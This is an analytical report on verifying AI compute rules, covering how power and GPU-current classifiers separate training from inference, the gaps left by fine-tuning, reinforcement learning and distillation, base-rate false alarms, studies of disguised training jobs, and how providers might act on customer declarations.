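Energy storage can smooth the load further. A battery or capacitor charges while the chips exchange gradients and supplies power while they compute, so the cable outside carries an almost constant load. *Active Filter Design for Buffering Datacenter-Scale Power Fluctuations from Training AI* (Jensen, Wilkins and colleagues, 2026) describes a working unit the team built, which handles up to 10 kilowatts and uses parts that cost $3,500. During a training job, the unit kept the rate of change in grid power within a set range without any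 changes to the job's software. Kimpson and colleagues did not simulate storage large enough to flatten the load completely, but they accept that it would hide the rhythm from a meter outside.

A verifier could respond by moving the meter to measure either the power between the storage and the chips or the energy flowing in and out of the storage, since both still rise and fall with every step. If the storage serves a whole building, one or two extra meters might be enough. But Choukse and colleagues conclude that the best place for the storage is inside each rack, where the equipment that converts mains power for the servers already is. The verifier would then need a meter inside every rack, and the owner would have to let people in to install and inspect the meters.

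Extra calculations and minimum power levels are harder to get around because they change the power the GPU itself draws, so moving a slow power meter closer would not help. A fast probe on the GPU's cables might still detect the weight update, but Gargiulo and Kulp did not test their probe on a GPU with power smoothing turned on.

A data centre may have to smooth its load to get a grid connection, so a flat power reading would not be evidence of wrongdoing. An agreement that relied on power meters would need to specify which kinds of smoothing the owner may use and where the verifier may measure.

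## Work that falls between the classes

The classifiers published in 2026 sort jobs into training, inference and work that isn't AI. Neither Gargiulo and Kulp's classifier nor Rahman and Tajdari's separates pre-training from fine-tuning, although several rules depend on the difference. Much of the work at AI companies also doesn't fit neatly into these classes.

### Pre-training and fine-tuning

Heim and colleagues divided a model's life into design, training, enhancement (which includes fine-tuning) and deployment, and expected providers to tell the stages apart partly by scale. But when they judged what was feasible, they named only large pre-training runs and inference. Fine-tuning is hard to distinguish from pre-training because the chips do the same work whether the weights start as random numbers or come from a finished model.

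The rhythm of the power draw doesn't reliably separate training from fine-tuning. In the simulations by Kimpson and colleagues, training ran at 0.5 to 1.5 steps per second and fine-tuning at 0.3 to 0.7. They drew speeds evenly from each range, so about half of the fine-tuning jobs and a fifth of the training runs fell in the overlap between 0.5 and 0.7. The ranges were assumptions, and a real pre-training run with 30-second steps would fall below both.

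In the simulations, power dropped by 80% of its peak in fine-tuning jobs, compared with 30% in pre-training runs. This difference would help a verifier who could meter one job alone. On a shared meter, though, a 3-megawatt fine-tuning job and an 8-megawatt pre-training run would both produce drops of 2.4 megawatts. Kimpson and colleagues accept that their tracker would also detect permitted fine-tuning, and that judging a run's size would require a separate estimate based on its total energy use.

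Loading model weights from storage does not, on its own, distinguish fine-tuning from pre-training. A provider might notice the transfer when a fine-tuning job starts by loading a finished model, but a pre-training run also reloads its weights whenever it restarts after a fault.

This leaves scale and duration. The table applies the rule of six operations per weight per token to four runs on the company's 4,000 H100s, at 34% utilisation.

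| Run | Operations | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning a 70-billion-weight model on 100 million tokens | 4.2 × 10^19 | 31 seconds |
| Pre-training a 7-billion-weight model on 2 trillion tokens | 8.4 × 10^22 | 17 hours |
| Continued pre-training of a 70-billion-weight model on 2 trillion tokens | 8.4 × 10^23 | 7 days |
| Pre-training a 70-billion-weight model on 15 trillion tokens | 6.3 × 10^24 | 54 days |

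Scale easily separates the first run from the last, but it puts the middle two in the wrong order. Continued pre-training, in which a developer trains an existing model on a large new body of text, takes ten times as much computing here as pre-training a small model from scratch.

Some work falls between the classes in practice. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes how the company, which makes a programming tool, built a model from Kimi K2.5, an open model with about a trillion weights. Cursor continued the pre-training on text that was mostly code, then used reinforcement learning. eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026) reports that a Cursor vice-president said only about a quarter of the computing used to make the final model went into the base model.

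Cursor's own training was therefore about three times as large as the original model's training, or about nine times the one-third limit in the EU's guidelines. A provider that used size to separate the two stages would have labelled them the wrong way round. It would also have needed to know which model Cursor started from. Readings from the chips would not have revealed this, and Cursor confirmed it only after users spotted references to Kimi.

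### Low-rank adaptation

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) is the light form of fine-tuning in both classifier studies. The developer freezes the original weights and trains two thin tables of numbers beside each large table of weights. A weight table with 8,192 rows and 8,192 columns has 67 million weights. If the thin tables are 16 numbers wide, together they hold about 262,000 numbers, or 0.4% as many.

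Freezing most of a model's weights weakens several signs of training. The backward pass still carries the error through every layer, but it can skip calculating gradients for the frozen weights. The job therefore needs about four operations per weight per token instead of six, which is only twice the arithmetic of inference. If 0.4% of the weights in a 70-billion-weight model were trained, each copy would have about half a gigabyte of gradients to exchange instead of 140. The weight update is also shorter, and Gargiulo and Kulp found that this leaves a briefer trace in the electrical current.

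Both studies nevertheless included ordinary LoRA jobs in their training class, so their overall accuracy figures of 97% and 98.2% cover these jobs. Missing a LoRA job would matter little under most laws. With LoRA, the small fine-tuning job in the table would take about 2.8 × 10^19 operations, far below any threshold. A miss would matter more at a site permitted to run only inference, or under BIS's 2025 warning about training for Chinese companies, which has no minimum size.

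LoRA is also used for more than small adjustments. *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?* (2026) uses it for reinforcement learning on mathematical problems, to study how robotics researchers should divide a fixed computing budget.

### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a model learns from its own attempts at a task. He, Li and colleagues (2025), in *History Rhymes*, describe the cycle as ByteDance, the Chinese technology company, runs it:

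1. The model generates several answers to each prompt, usually 16.
2. A program or another model scores the answers, for example by running tests on code.
3. A training stage runs forward and backward passes on the answers and updates the weights, so that high-scoring answers become more likely.
4. The copies that generate answers receive the new weights, and the cycle starts again.

Generating the answers uses the chips in the same way as ordinary inference, and it takes up most of the training time. *EfficientRollout* (2026) and *Accelerating RL Post-Training Rollouts via System-Integrated Speculative Decoding* (2026) measured somewhat smaller shares than He and colleagues. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, cites earlier measurements ranging from about 70% to over 90% and shows that the share rises as answers get longer.

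| Study | Job | Share of time spent generating |
|---|---|---|
| *EfficientRollout* | Model with 7 billion weights | 58% to 71% |
| *Accelerating RL Post-Training Rollouts via System-Integrated Speculative Decoding* | Two training set-ups | 65% to 72% |
| He and colleagues | 32 billion weights, code | 84% |
| He and colleagues | 32 billion weights, mathematics | 91% |
| He and colleagues | Answers of up to 32,000 tokens or more | Over 95% |

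Engineers are trying to reduce these figures. One method uses little compute to guess several tokens ahead, then has the model check them together. In one of the two set-ups in the second row, this cut generation from 100 seconds per cycle to 57, which was still roughly half of the cycle. The training stage stayed at about 31 seconds.

Generation accounts for a much smaller share of a reinforcement learning run's operations than of its time. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) counts two operations per weight to generate a token and six to train on it. If the run trains once on everything it generates, generation accounts for a quarter of the operations. Generation takes so long because the chips spend most of that time waiting for memory or for each other. In one of He and colleagues' runs, the first GPU to finish its answers then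 sat idle for about 76% of the generation stage.

Differences in chip utilisation complicate compute accounting. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, assume utilisation of 15% to 35% for pre-training but 5% to 20% for reinforcement learning, and as low as 1% in their appendix. At 34% utilisation, the company's 4,000 chips would pass the EU's threshold in 90 days. At 10%, they would perform about 3 × 10^24 operations in that time, less than a third of the threshold. A provider that used 34% as the default for every job would overstate the compute in the second case more than threefold.

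#### What a classifier would see

Neither of the 2026 classifier studies lists reinforcement learning among its training jobs, so their accuracy on it is unknown. Its timing suggests that it would be hard to classify. *SortedRL* (2026) reports that one generation stage for a 32-billion-weight reasoning model typically lasts 15 to 20 minutes. A classifier using 30-second windows would therefore get at least 30 windows of inference in a row, followed by about two minutes of training if generation took 90% of the cycle.

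A provider that flagged a job only when most of a day's windows looked like training would never flag this job, even if the classifier labelled every window correctly. The provider could instead look for an unusual number of training windows. At Rahman and Tajdari's published error rates, the classifier would flag about 360 of each chip's 2,880 daily windows as training, compared with about 90 for inference alone. That difference is large enough to notice, provided that the false alarm rate for a chatbot service running only inference stays near the published rate.

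The pattern within each cycle might also help. In one cycle that *EfficientRollout* measured, half of the answers were complete within 10 seconds and 99% within 30, but the last took 123. The load on the chips therefore drops as answers finish, before the training burst begins. A busy chatbot would fill the gaps with new requests. No one has tested whether a classifier could use this difference, and developers have good reason to remove the idle time because it wastes money.

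A power meter would face the same problem, since most five-minute recordings of the whole job would contain no training.

#### Generation on separate machines

Many developers no longer switch the same chips between inference and training. One group of machines generates answers continuously while another trains the model on those answers. For Composer 2, Cursor hired Fireworks AI to generate the answers on clusters in the United States and Europe. A classifier monitoring only those clusters would have correctly detected inference but missed that the answers were being used for training.

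The traffic between the two groups is small. After every training step, Cursor uploaded only the changes to the weights, which compressed to a few gigabytes. The generating clusters downloaded these changes from shared storage, so they needed no direct connection to the training cluster. At 5 gigabytes per step, the traffic would take 16,000 steps to reach the 80-terabyte limit in the earlier example of linking split jobs.

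The weight updates may be the best clue, because these machines received new weights at every step, whereas a chatbot keeps the same weights until its owner releases a new version. If a provider could detect repeated writes to the memory that holds the weights, it might recognise both halves of the run. Where the answers go could also help, since Cursor's went to programs that tested the model's code, while a public chatbot's go to thousands of users.

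#### How large this stage has become

Reinforcement learning used to be a small addition to pre-training. Epoch AI says that companies put their limited computing into it because it began small and gave large returns, and that it has since grown much faster than pre-training. According to the newsletter SemiAnalysis, OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o, so a verifier looking for a new pre-training run behind each of these models would not have found one.

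Companies rarely publish how they divide their computing, and the best division may depend on scale. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) found that the ideal share for reinforcement learning rose from about 20% for a model with 50 million weights to about 28% for one with 680 million. These models are tiny, so the direction of the trend is more informative than the percentages.

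The boundary between training stages may disappear. *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* (2026) tests a method that mixes ordinary training text into the reinforcement-learning updates. The method did better than separate stages on small and large budgets, but not always on medium ones. If developers adopted it, a rule about "pre-training" would need a new definition of the term before anyone could try to verify compliance.

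### Synthetic data, distillation and evaluation

A company that generates text for later training is running inference, but the law may still count that computing, as the EU's does. If the model that writes the text is the same size as the one that learns from it, generation adds two operations to every six of training. Generation takes a much larger share when a large model teaches a small one. With a 400-billion-weight teacher and an 8-billion-weight student, it accounts for 94% of the operations, which a provider that counted only training would leave out.

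Bulk generation and a job that summarises a company's archives both run steadily and keep their output inside the cluster. To tell them apart, a provider would have to know what happens to the text afterwards.

Distillation, which trains a model on the outputs of another model (the teacher), can leave even less evidence when the teacher belongs to someone else. Denain and Wu cite Anthropic's disclosure that the Chinese developer MiniMax extracted more than 13 million exchanges from Claude. At 2,000 generated tokens per exchange, that would be 26 billion tokens, the amount DeepSeek's service produced in about four hours in 2025. The teacher's computing would be hard to distinguish from ordinary customer traffic. Anthropic could find the pattern in its account records, which a cloud provider would not have.

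Distillation and reinforcement learning are also becoming harder to tell apart. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes training the model, during its reinforcement-learning run, to imitate a version of itself that had received a hint. Cursor also used 25 times as many synthetic tasks as it had for Composer 2.

Evaluation, or testing a model on a set of problems, is inference that most rules would not restrict, but it may look like training. Kimpson and colleagues warn that bulk evaluation may produce a rhythm like that of training because it repeats the same operations in step across many chips. Cursor also evaluated Composer 2 during its training and automatically moved GPUs to the evaluation servers as needed, so the use of a given machine could change several times in one project.

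### Experiments and scientific models

Most of the computing that AI developers use for research does not go into training the models they release. Denain and Wu estimate that final training runs accounted for 9.6% of OpenAI's spending on research computing in 2024. The figures for two smaller Chinese companies, Z.ai and MiniMax, were 12.3% and 22.6% over roughly the following year. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic data and models that the companies never released.

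These estimates are shares of spending. Final runs probably account for a larger share of operations than of spending, because experiments leave chips idle more often. The estimates also exclude the cost of serving customers. Even so, a verifier inside a leading laboratory should expect to find many training jobs for each one that matters for verification.

Records from cloud platforms suggest that most jobs are small. Alibaba Cloud's training service averages around 20 GPUs per job, and the Huawei cluster that LLMPrism analysed averaged about 150. A few very large jobs could raise these averages. Both platforms are for training, so the averages don't show how much inference runs alongside training.

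Small jobs are easy to clear under most laws. Twenty H100s running at full speed for 90 days could perform about 1.5 × 10^23 operations, well below the 10^25 threshold. But the treaty that Scher and colleagues proposed would require monitoring for a job of that size. A laboratory could run hundreds of such experiments at once, and their readings would not show whether they were separate projects or parts of the work on one model.

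Scientists also train neural networks, for instance to forecast the weather or predict the shapes of proteins. A classifier would be correct to label this work as training, but the label doesn't show which rule applies. The EU's systemic-risk duties cover general-purpose models, so a weather model would normally fall outside them. Executive Order 14110 set a threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequences that was a thousand times lower than its general threshold. Heim and colleagues concluded that a provider could not check what data a job used without seeing the code or data, although confidential computing might one day let customers prove what data they used.

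### What rules would want to know

For each kind of work, the table compares the answer a rule on training would need with what a provider's measurements could offer.

| Work | Answer a rule would want | What measurements could show |
|---|---|---|
| Continued pre-training and large fine-tuning | Training, its size and the original model | Training and its approximate size |
| LoRA | Training, usually too small to matter | Training, in tests on up to eight GPUs |
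| Reinforcement learning on shared machines | One training run, including generation | Perhaps training, from long recordings |
| Generation for reinforcement learning on separate machines | Part of a training run | Inference, unless frequent weight changes are visible |
| Synthetic data and distillation | Part of the total under the EU's Act | Inference, without its purpose |
| Evaluation | Inference | Inference, with some risk of a false alarm from a power meter |
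| Small experiments | Training, and which model it served | Training and its size |
| Scientific neural networks | Training, and the type of model or data | Training |

### Three ways to respond

One response is to build classifiers with finer classes. This is worth trying for reinforcement learning, because a sensor might detect the physical effects of its cycle of generation, training and new weights. It is much less promising for fine-tuning, synthetic data and scientific models, because identifying them depends on where the weights came from, who will use the text and what the data describes, respectively. The customer would have to declare these facts, and the provider could at most check whether the declared size was plausible.

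Regulators could instead count all of a customer's computing towards one total. That total would include both halves of a reinforcement-learning run and the generation of all synthetic data, as long as someone added up the customer's use of different providers. It would also include the extra reasoning at inference that Caputo worried about. But legislators chose the limits of 10^25 and 10^26 operations for single models, so every large chatbot would eventually pass them, as would laboratories whose experiments used far more computing than their final models.

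A provider could reduce this problem by subtracting from a customer's total any inference that the customer can show it sold to users, using service logs that match the traffic leaving the data centre. Generation for training would stay in the total because its output doesn't go to the public. The provider would then need evidence only for the work that a customer wanted to exclude. This seems a better use of classification than trying to label every job, although a company with a large private deployment might struggle to show that its inference should be excluded.

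The third option is to regulate the developer rather than the job. California already does this in part, since some duties in SB 53 depend on a company's revenue. A law could also base duties on spending on research computing, which auditors can check and which MiniMax and Z.ai disclosed when they listed their shares. Those duties would apply whether the money went to pre-training, reinforcement learning or failed experiments.

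The threshold would be hard to choose. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research computing in 2024, while Z.ai spent $216 million and MiniMax $141 million in the 12-month periods that Denain and Wu examined. A threshold of $1 billion would have left out both Chinese companies. Firms that start from someone else's open model, as Cursor did, can also build a strong system without paying for all the computing behind it.

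National laws about testing and reporting can avoid most of the problems in the table by regulating developers, and total computing can be used to check what developers declare. These measures would not be enough for a treaty that limits training but allows inference, because its verifier would still have to tell a cluster that serves a chatbot from one that generates answers for a training run elsewhere.

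## False alarms, rare violations and disguised jobs

Most customers who declare that a large job is not training will probably be telling the truth. When violations are rare, even an accurate classifier produces mostly false alarms.

Suppose a provider checks 1,000 large jobs that customers declared as something other than training, and five of them are actually training. At the rates from Rahman and Tajdari's main test, 98.9% detection and 3.06% false alarms, the classifier flags about five training jobs and about 30 of the 995 correctly declared jobs, so only about one in seven flagged jobs is training.

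The general formula is:

*share of flags that are right = (b × d) / (b × d + (1 − b) × f)*

Here *b* is the base rate (the share of jobs that are hidden training), *d* is the detection rate and *f* is the false-alarm rate. In Rahman and Tajdari's test, 97.39% of flags were right, but more than half of their test data was training. In the example, a much smaller share of the same classifier's flags are right because the mix of jobs is different.

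| Assumption, for 1,000 jobs | True flags | False flags | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published rates, 5 hidden training jobs | 4.9 | 30.4 | 14% |
| Detection rate of 100% | 5.0 | 30.4 | 14% |
| False-alarm rate of 1% | 4.9 | 10.0 | 33% |
| False-alarm rate of 0.5% | 4.9 | 5.0 | 50% |
| False-alarm rate of 0.1% | 4.9 | 1.0 | 83% |
| Published rates, 1 hidden training job | 1.0 | 30.6 | 3% |

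Cutting false alarms would greatly increase the share of flagged jobs that are hidden training, which would hardly change even if the classifier caught every training job. The classifier's results are much more reliable for ruling out hidden training than for proving it. One job in 200 is hidden training before the check, but if the published rates hold, only about one in 17,500 of the unflagged jobs is.

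Computer security has had this problem for decades. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, imagined a small network that produced a million log records a day, about 20 of them from intruders. If a detector flagged all 20 and only one in every 100,000 harmless records, about a third of its alarms would still be false. Axelsson expected that security staff would soon learn to ignore a detector with a higher false-alarm rate. Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, wrote that the problem remained and that people still lacked a clear idea of what counts as a low false-alarm rate.

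A cloud provider is better placed because it runs far fewer large jobs than a network has log records. A few employees could review 35 flags, as long as each one led to an inquiry before any report to a regulator.

*Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* describes the same dilemma in network security, where responding to every alarm is expensive when hackers are rare, but ignoring alarms makes the detector useless. The paper proposes policies based on waiting before responding. This could suit AI training, since a large run lasts weeks or months, giving the provider time to look again.

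### Taking more readings

The 3.06% false-alarm rate is for a single 30-second window, so the example assumes a provider checks one window per job. If errors in different windows were independent, requiring flags in two windows would cut the false-alarm rate to 0.09%. About one false flag would remain, and 84% of flags would be correct. Requiring three would remove nearly all false flags.

Readings of the same job are not independent, however. If a chatbot resembles training on Monday because it processes long prompts, it will probably resemble training on Tuesday too. Suppose 2% of honest jobs look like training in every window, and the other false alarms are scattered at random. Requiring three flags removes the random errors but leaves about 20 honest jobs flagged, so only one flagged job in five is flagged correctly. Another month of monitoring would not clear those honest jobs.

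Missed training can persist in the same way. Kimpson and colleagues simulated 200 disguised day-long training runs, holding each run's average speed and background jobs constant. With their strongest disguise, 15 of the runs triggered the power detector in at most 2% of five-minute readings, close to the 1% rate for an honest data centre. These runs were therefore very hard to tell from honest work.

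They combined a day's readings as follows:

1. They compared each reading's score with 5,000 scores from simulated honest data centres. The share of honest scores at least as high is roughly *p*.
2. They converted *p* into a weight, 1/(2√*p*). A reading in the top 1% of honest scores has a weight of 5, and one in the middle has a weight of about 0.7.
3. They multiplied the weights together as new readings arrived, and raised an alarm if the product went above 1,000.

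The weights average about 1 for an honest data centre, so the product has at most about a one-in-1,000 chance of ever passing 1,000, however long the verifier watches. If a training run scored higher than all 5,000 honest readings twice in a row, it would set off the alarm within ten minutes.

The guarantee depends on the honest readings being independent. The simulated readings were close enough to independent, but Kimpson and colleagues warn that false alarms could be more closely related in practice, for instance if the same background jobs run for weeks. They recommend using readings from the site itself to set the alarm level.

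Checking a different signal may therefore help more than repeating the same measurement. Suppose the provider follows up its 35 flags with a network traffic test that confirms 90% of the real training jobs and wrongly confirms 5% of the honest ones. About 4.5 true flags and 1.5 false ones would remain, so three-quarters of the remaining flags would be correct. These rates are invented, and the gain would be smaller if both tests misclassified the same honest jobs.

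False alarms also add up across chips. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* describes a monitor that compares a GPU's current with recordings of the work its operator has declared. It raises an alarm when at least three of five consecutive readings differ from the recordings. The monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work on one GPU. At that rate, monitors on the company's 4,000 chips would raise about 450 false alarms an hour.

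One alarm is too few to estimate a rate reliably, but a verifier clearly could not investigate each GPU's alarms separately. It could instead investigate only when many GPUs trigger alarms together, as they should during a large training run. The test covered only one GPU, so it could not show how often honest work would also trigger alarms on many GPUs at once.

### Where to set the threshold

The right threshold for flagging a job depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be. If a missed training run does harm *M* and a false flag does harm *F*, a job is worth flagging when the probability that it is training exceeds *F*/(*F* + *M*).

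A regulator looking for hidden training might consider a missed run 50 times as bad as an unnecessary inquiry, so it should look into any job with more than a 2% chance of being training. A provider that fears losing customers might consider a wrong accusation four times as bad as a missed run, so it would accuse a customer only if that chance was above 80%.

Neither the regulator nor the provider can compare these figures directly with the probability that the classifier reports. Rahman and Tajdari gave training and other work equal weight when they trained the classifier, so an output of 90% means odds of nine to one only if half of all jobs are training. In the example, the odds of training were 1 to 199 before classification, so an output of 90% means odds of 9 to 199, or a chance of about 4%. The regulator would investigate this job, but the provider would not. To match their thresholds,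 the regulator should act on outputs above about 80% and the provider on outputs above about 99.9%.

A provider could use both thresholds, making its own inquiries at the lower one and reporting customers only at the higher one. But a provider free to choose the thresholds could avoid upsetting customers by hardly ever flagging anyone. A regulator that relied on the provider would probably want to set a minimum detection rate and use known training jobs to test whether the provider meets it.

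The choice of alarm level matters less when the two kinds of work look very different. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* reports results for alarm levels that allowed between 1% and 10% of individual readings of declared work to be flagged. At every level, the monitor caught all 188 periods of hidden training and raised at most four false alarms. The tests used one small model on one GPU, and the two kinds of work would probably be harder to tell apart in a busy data centre.

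### Classifiers that go out of date

A classifier learns what jobs look like on particular chips with particular software, and both change. For example, GB200 GPUs can smooth their own power draw, and reinforcement learning has added long periods of inference to training. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier worked well on NVIDIA chips that were not in its training data, but that test is weak evidence of how it would handle new ways of training or serving models.

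Some changes will make the classifier flag honest work. When the recordings for the current monitor left out prompt processing, it flagged every reading of prompt processing as suspicious. An honest company that added a new service could be flagged in the same way. Such errors are at least easy to notice, because customers will complain.

Missed training is harder to notice. In one test, the monitor had learned only what generating answers looks like, but its alarm level was set using recordings of an idle GPU as well. The idle readings scored as so unusual that the alarm level ended up above the scores for training. The monitor then missed all 188 periods of hidden training and raised no false alarms, so it appeared to be working. A provider could make a similar mistake after a software update by raising the alarm level to stop false alarms without retraining the classifier.

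The provider would not notice the problem from its own flags, because so few of them are correct. If the detection rate in the 1,000-job example fell from 98.9% to 50%, the number of flags would fall only from about 35 to 33.

The provider can check by running a job it knows to be training. In the same experiment, the working monitor flagged every reading from known training, while the faulty one flagged 0.17%. Jobs that customers declare as training could provide more test cases at no extra cost, since few customers have a reason to falsely declare training. These checks would show whether the classifier still recognises ordinary training, but not whether it would catch a disguised job.

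The published tests don't show how often a provider would need to retrain the monitor. The current one is based on recordings that span only days, while a treaty or cloud contract could last for years.

### Results on disguised jobs

A customer may disguise a job by altering it to look like another class of workload. Three studies have measured how often a detector still catches such jobs.

| Study | What it tested | Detection rate | Cost of the disguise |
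|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | 18 kinds of disguise, each new to the classifier | 95.2% on average | Not measured |
| Rahman and Tajdari | The four of these that used several GPUs | At least 99.6% | Not measured |
| Rahman and Tajdari | Worst case, by someone who had studied an earlier classifier | 43% | Not measured |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | Three kinds, each new to the classifier | At least 99% | 28% to 69% of training speed, across all four kinds |
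| Gargiulo and Kulp | A fourth kind | 48% to 88%; at least 98% with an added rule | Included in the range above |
| Kimpson and colleagues | Strongest disguise | 27% of five-minute readings; 87% of runs within a day | 93% more computing |
| Kimpson and colleagues | A second form of the same disguise | 45% of five-minute readings; all runs within six hours | 267% more computing |

The rates are not directly comparable, because the studies used different signals, disguises and lengths of recording.

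Rahman and Tajdari's average detection rate of 95.2% is encouraging, but a customer trying to avoid detection would choose the best disguise available. Detection fell below 90% for five of the 20 kinds of disguise they tested. The average excludes two of the 20 that relied on knowledge of how an earlier classifier worked, and including them lowers it to 92.2%. At the worst-case rate of 43%, the classifier in the 1,000-job example would catch about two of the five hidden training jobs, and only one in 15 of its flags would be correct.

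Once the classifier had been trained on examples of a disguise, it detected every job that used that disguise. This helps a provider that keeps testing new disguises and retraining the classifier. A verifier that might get only one chance to catch a run would benefit less, since it would have no examples of a disguise that nobody had used before.

The multi-GPU result is probably the most relevant to large training runs, which need thousands of chips, but it covers only four kinds of disguise on servers with up to eight GPUs. Rahman and Tajdari conclude that hiding training would be uneconomic at frontier scale, but they did not measure how much their disguises slowed training. They found that the parts of a desktop computer outside the GPU drew 180 to 230 watts during some disguised jobs, compared with 68 to 80 watts during ordinary AI and scientific work. A power meter at the wall could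 catch jobs that the GPU's own readings missed.

Gargiulo and Kulp designed their added rule after seeing which disguise their first classifier missed, so the 98% is evidence that they could fix a known weakness. A new disguise might still get through. The rule caused no extra false alarms on the recordings they used to set it, but caused some on recordings they had held back. Raising the false alarm rate by even one percentage point would add about ten false flags in the 1,000-job example.

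A training run that normally takes 90 days would take 125 days with the reported 28% loss of speed and about 290 days with the 69% loss. The customer would pay for the chips throughout, and the provider would have more time to notice the job.

Kimpson and colleagues tested eight kinds of disguise in 46 settings. In 43 of those settings, their power detector caught at least 95% of the five-minute readings. The strongest disguise hid 73% of readings, but the day-long test, which combines readings over time, caught 44% of the runs that used it within an hour, 75% within six hours and 87% within a day. The test would have missed nearly all of the remaining 13% however long it continued.

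The strongest disguise also required less extra computing than the second form, so customers would not have to pay more for better concealment. The researchers measured the extra computing by training a model with only 30 million weights, and better tuning reduced it from 93% to 81%. They do not know whether the figure would be similar for a frontier model. Doubling the computing bill would deter most companies, but a government that considered the model vital to its security might be willing to pay.

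The newest result is better for the verifier. The monitor that compares a GPU's electric current with recordings of declared work flagged at least 99.9% of readings that contained training, including training disguised in five ways, without using any examples of training. It typically raised an alarm three seconds after hidden training began. But the verifier needs complete and genuine recordings, and nobody has yet tested the monitor against an operator who adjusts a disguise to evade it.

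### The energy argument

Rahman and Tajdari argue that the backward pass gives the detector a physical advantage. They conclude that training uses three times as much energy per token as inference. A customer can move this energy use around or do less training, but cannot avoid it.

The argument holds for a fixed number of tokens on equally efficient hardware, but an outside observer doesn't see the tokens. At 34% utilisation, an H100 can train a 70-billion-weight model on about 800 tokens a second or use it to process about 2,400 tokens of users' prompts a second. Both jobs perform the same number of operations per second and could draw similar power.

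Even per token, the energy ratio varies more than the ratio of arithmetic operations, because chips also use power while they wait for memory. Suppose an H100 runs at only 5% utilisation when it generates text and draws half its maximum power of 700 watts. It produces about 350 tokens a second, so it uses about one joule per token. Training at full power and 34% utilisation would use slightly less, about 0.9 joules per token.

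Rahman and Tajdari cite measurements from Microsoft's data centres in which inference drew less power than training. But their classifier ignores absolute power levels when it separates training from inference, so its success is not evidence for the energy argument.

A verifier with a trustworthy token count could use this argument. If a company logged 800 prompt tokens per second per chip but used the energy expected for 2,400, the verifier could ask what the rest of the energy was for. The extra use might come from inefficient software. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* finds that the energy needed for each operation varies so much that power readings alone give only a loose bound on how much computing could be hidden.

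Physical limits on computing speed are more helpful for compute accounting. A training run of 10^25 operations would take the company's 4,000 chips about 86 days at 34% utilisation, and a disguise that required 93% more computing would extend the run to about 166 days. The provider would see the longer booking in its own records, but it would still need other evidence that the chips were training a model.

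## What makes a classification usable as evidence of compliance

Training a model is usually legal. It becomes a violation only if the developer exceeds a limit, skips a required report or lacks a licence, so a correct "training" label is not enough to show that anyone broke a rule. The provider needs something to compare the label with, which is the customer's declaration in the process that Heim and colleagues propose.

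### From a declaration to a report

The process applies only to customers whose hardware could train a frontier model. The provider verifies the customer's identity and asks how the customer will use the hardware, or what each large job is. A classifier then checks this declaration automatically, and staff look more closely if the classifier's result does not match the declaration or has low confidence.

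The declaration changes what the provider has to prove. Suppose the company with 4,000 chips declares that it is running a chatbot, and the provider later proves that it trained a model. The company has made a false declaration, however small the model was. Without the declaration, the provider would have to show that the training run broke a rule, which usually means counting its operations.

Declarations also help honest customers. In an example from Heim and colleagues, a developer training several small models can say so before anyone mistakes them for one large model. But a declaration has to be specific enough for measurements to contradict it, such as "inference on 4,000 chips until March" rather than "AI services".

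After a flag, Heim and colleagues would let providers do anything from asking for an explanation, as a bank does about a suspicious payment, to cutting off the customer. They do not say how much evidence each step needs. With hidden training as rare as in the previous section's example, only about one flag in seven is correct, which suggests an order like this:

| What the provider knows | What it can justify |
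|---|---|
| The classifier's result and the declaration disagree | A question to the customer |
| The customer's answer does not explain the readings | Closer readings and a request for evidence, such as service logs |
| A different kind of signal also points to undeclared training | A report to the regulator, and perhaps a temporary limit on the customer's chips |
| An investigation has confirmed a violation | Stopping the job, ending the customer's access or a fine |

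For the third row, Heim and colleagues suggest that providers report a customer only when they have reasonable grounds to suspect a violation. Temporarily limiting a customer requires more caution than reporting one. A training run can save its progress and resume after a pause, but a chatbot's users lose service immediately, so a mistaken pause does the most harm to customers who truthfully said they were running a chatbot. Providers usually have time to question the customer first, since a week is less than a tenth of a 90-day training run. Customers would also need a way to appeal.

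Where the law does not require a report, as in California and New York, a provider that found undeclared training would have to rely mainly on its own terms of service.

An international Verifier could follow a similar sequence. Baker and colleagues suggest that it could request clarification, investigate a specific site, demand more intrusive checks there, and then demand a pause or impose a partial penalty. They add that an agreement could treat a refusal to cooperate as a violation in itself. Without such a rule, a government could leave every flag unanswered.

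### Providers that train their own models

This process depends on the provider being willing to report what it finds. A provider that trains its own models or has a large stake in a developer has little reason to do so. Heim and colleagues warn that such firms have unusually strong incentives to collude on false reports, and say a company should not be able to avoid the rules by calling its work internal.

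One way to catch false records is for inspectors to make unannounced visits and compare the chips in the building with a registry of chip sales and transfers. They could also run their own training job to see whether the company's classifier flags it. Visits are better at exposing false records about hardware than about jobs, because inspectors can examine the chips but can't observe a job that ended before they arrived.

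Employees may know what a cluster was running last month. Baker and colleagues propose letting staff confidentially read some of their employer's declarations and meet the Verifier regularly in person. An engineer who had spent the summer training a model on a cluster would notice if the company had declared that cluster inference-only. Anonymous reporting and financial rewards could encourage people to come forward.

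Many people work on a large model, so there are many potential witnesses. Published contributor lists include 287 people for OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 for Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 for Google's Gemini. However, a company could limit a secret project to a few trusted employees, and there would be fewer potential witnesses if AI systems did more of the engineering.

Heim and colleagues call for outside scrutiny but do not explain how it would work. An auditor would probably need the original readings, not just the company's conclusions, to do a useful check. The auditor could then run a separate classifier on the readings and check that they cover every chip. A financial audit could also help, since a company would have to explain large spending on computing that did not match its declared work. Baker and colleagues treat financial audits as a supplement because companies can forge documents.

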